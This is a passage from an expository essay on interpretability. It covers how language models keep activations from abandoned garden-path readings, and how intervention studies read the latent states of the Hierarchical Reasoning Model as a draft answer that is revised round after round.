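The two models differ more once the rest of the sentence arrives. In the "threw up" network, the words "a ball" reduce VOMIT's activation, but in a language model that reads from left to right, later words can't change the activations at an earlier word. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studies how this affects sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The model computes its activations at "the deer" when the deer still seems to be what the man hunted. The word "ran" shows that this reading is wrong,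 but those activations stay the same, and the model can still use them when it processes later words.

Ding gave models a sentence of this kind followed by the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed". On average across 22 models, the misleading sentence roughly doubled the odds that a model would treat a following phrase like "the baby" as the thing washed. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the deer really is hunted. To separate the misreading from other influences, Ding subtracted the effects of similar sentences that had a comma after the verb, or a verb like "slept" that can't take an object.

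Ding then located the source of the effect in nine models. Replacing the activations for "the deer" with those from a version with a comma, in which the deer is never the object, left only 37% of the effect on average, and almost none in the two largest models. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. In seven models, Ding also replaced the activations for "the deer" with others from the same mistaken reading in a different context. This kept 70% to 111% of the effect, so the effect depends on the reading that the activations carry.

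The whole set of activations for "the deer" thus passed a causal test, but a single direction found by a probe did much less well. The probe could tell objects from subjects with 96% to 99% accuracy, but shifting the activations along its direction reduced the effect more than random shifts in only three of seven models. The models seem to use a representation of the role that is spread more widely than this one direction.

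We can still describe the model as first taking the deer to be the object and then the subject. But unlike PROPEL, which replaces VOMIT, the second reading doesn't replace the first. Each has its own place in the text, so a self-contained description has to include both. The closest parallel in the older networks is Cottrell's "deck", where the card definition stays active after the network has settled on the ship meaning.

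An account that includes the abandoned reading also predicts behaviour that the model's final interpretation alone doesn't. Ding had 12 models write continuations and applied the same controls. On average, the misleading sentence raised the share of continuations in which the verb took an object by 5 percentage points. In a plain comparison with the comma version, though, the share was lower after the misleading sentence in seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models, because the models often wrote another misleading sentence of the same kind, in which the verb has no object. With those continuations excluded, the share was higher after the misleading sentence than after the comma version in all 12 models.

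Information can also keep influencing a model's predictions after an explicit correction. Ding gave nine models texts like "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the odds of predicting the old day rather than the new one for the meeting were between about 1.8 and 10 times as high as with a text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner.

Whether the abandoned object reading counts as a step also depends on the task, since it can be a step in continuing a text without being one in answering a question about it. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2, a larger model, questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." The features that affected its answers barely overlapped with those it had used to predict the next word, and altering the next-word features hardly changed the answers. Ding likewise found that when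 models answered such questions about a sentence wrongly, that sentence didn't influence later text more strongly.

### Solving puzzles in hidden states

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is more like the settling networks of the 1980s, because it revises the same activations many times before it gives a final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built it from two connected parts, each with its own state:

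$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle. The low-level state $z_L$ changes several times while the high-level state $z_H$ stays fixed, and then $z_H$ changes once. After a few of these cycles the model reads an answer from $z_H$, and it can start another round from where it stopped. The model had only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples for each task, but it solved difficult Sudoku puzzles and found the shortest routes through large mazes.

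Wang and colleagues intended the high-level part for slow, abstract planning and the low-level part for fast, detailed computation. They found that $z_L$ approaches a stable state, then moves towards a new one each time $z_H$ changes, much as the "threw up" network settles again after each phrase. If the design works as intended, it already separates algorithm from implementation. The successive values of $z_H$ would be the algorithm's steps, and the updates of $z_L$ would produce each step from the one before.

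The researchers decoded grids from the model's intermediate states to see what it was doing. In mazes, the early grids contained several possible routes, and the later ones no longer included the dead ends. In Sudoku, the sequence resembled depth-first search with backtracking, in which a solver tries a digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction, and then goes back to try another.

These grids are weak evidence of a search. In training, the model has to produce the correct answer at the end of every round, so we expect its state at that point to decode to a draft answer whatever method the model uses. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which decodes similar grids, calls them "observational sanity checks rather than causal evidence".

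Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on the two states. They let the model run for 16 rounds on each Sudoku and found that:

- setting $z_H$ to zero in a single round reduced the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points in the first round and 26 points in the last;
- preventing $z_H$ from changing after the first round cost 9.1 points, but preventing $z_L$ from changing cost almost nothing;
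- moving a later $z_H$ into an earlier round improved the result slightly;
- replacing $z_H$ with the state from another puzzle pulled the answer towards that puzzle, and even altered some of the digits printed in the original grid.

Swapping states between puzzles is the most useful of these tests because the model could have produced the substituted state itself. Setting a state to zero might do damage only because such a state never occurs in normal use. The results support the view that $z_H$ holds a draft solution, which the model gradually improves.

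In mazes, $z_L$ and $z_H$ seem to play different roles. From the fifth round on, replacing $z_L$ with the state from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing $z_H$ had little effect until the last round. The low-level state, $z_L$, therefore carries most of the information about the unfinished route, and $z_H$ matters mainly when the model produces its answer. The name "low-level" is thus not enough reason to classify a state as implementational.

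### What the hierarchy adds

The hierarchy doesn't seem to account for the model's success either. Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with a transformer that repeatedly updates a single state, and the transformer solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles. Transformers without repeated updates did much worse.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a different benchmark, where the task is to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. A transformer of similar size did about as well as HRM. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, in which the model tries to improve its previous result. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also found that training a model on its answer after every round seems to be a main source of good performance on Sudoku and this benchmark.

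*Less is More* (2025) replaces HRM's two parts with one small network and interprets the two states more simply, as the current answer and the reasoning used to improve it. According to ARC Prize, this model solved 45% of the test puzzles in the benchmark's first version with only 7 million weights. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* reports 32% for HRM, though on a different set of test puzzles. The smaller model's success shows that the planning hierarchy isn't necessary, although HRM could still use it to some extent.

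The evidence therefore favours repeated revision of a draft over planning or search as HRM's algorithm. If HRM works this way, stopping early should usually give a complete but worse answer, and further rounds should help more with Sudoku than with mazes, where the draft is nearly finished after the first round. Rodrigues and Kang's results match both predictions. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) is more sceptical and describes HRM as a structured guesser. Choosing the answer by a vote across several attempts improved accuracy on Sudoku, which makes sense if a single run can settle on a bad guess.

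The draft is hard to divide into smaller steps. From $z_H$, a probe could predict with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule. An algorithm that corrects a draft would plausibly use this information. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions the probes had found, the model did no worse than when they removed random ones. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the states. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. The model may still check the rules, but in a form these methods don't isolate.

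Researchers could test for backtracking more directly. Suppose a solver puts a 5 in one cell and fills in three others because of it. If the 5 turns out to be wrong, backtracking removes all four digits, while a model that revises the whole grid might keep any that still fit. Researchers could change one digit in the draft and see what happens to the others, but they would first need a way to change that digit without disturbing the rest of $z_H$.
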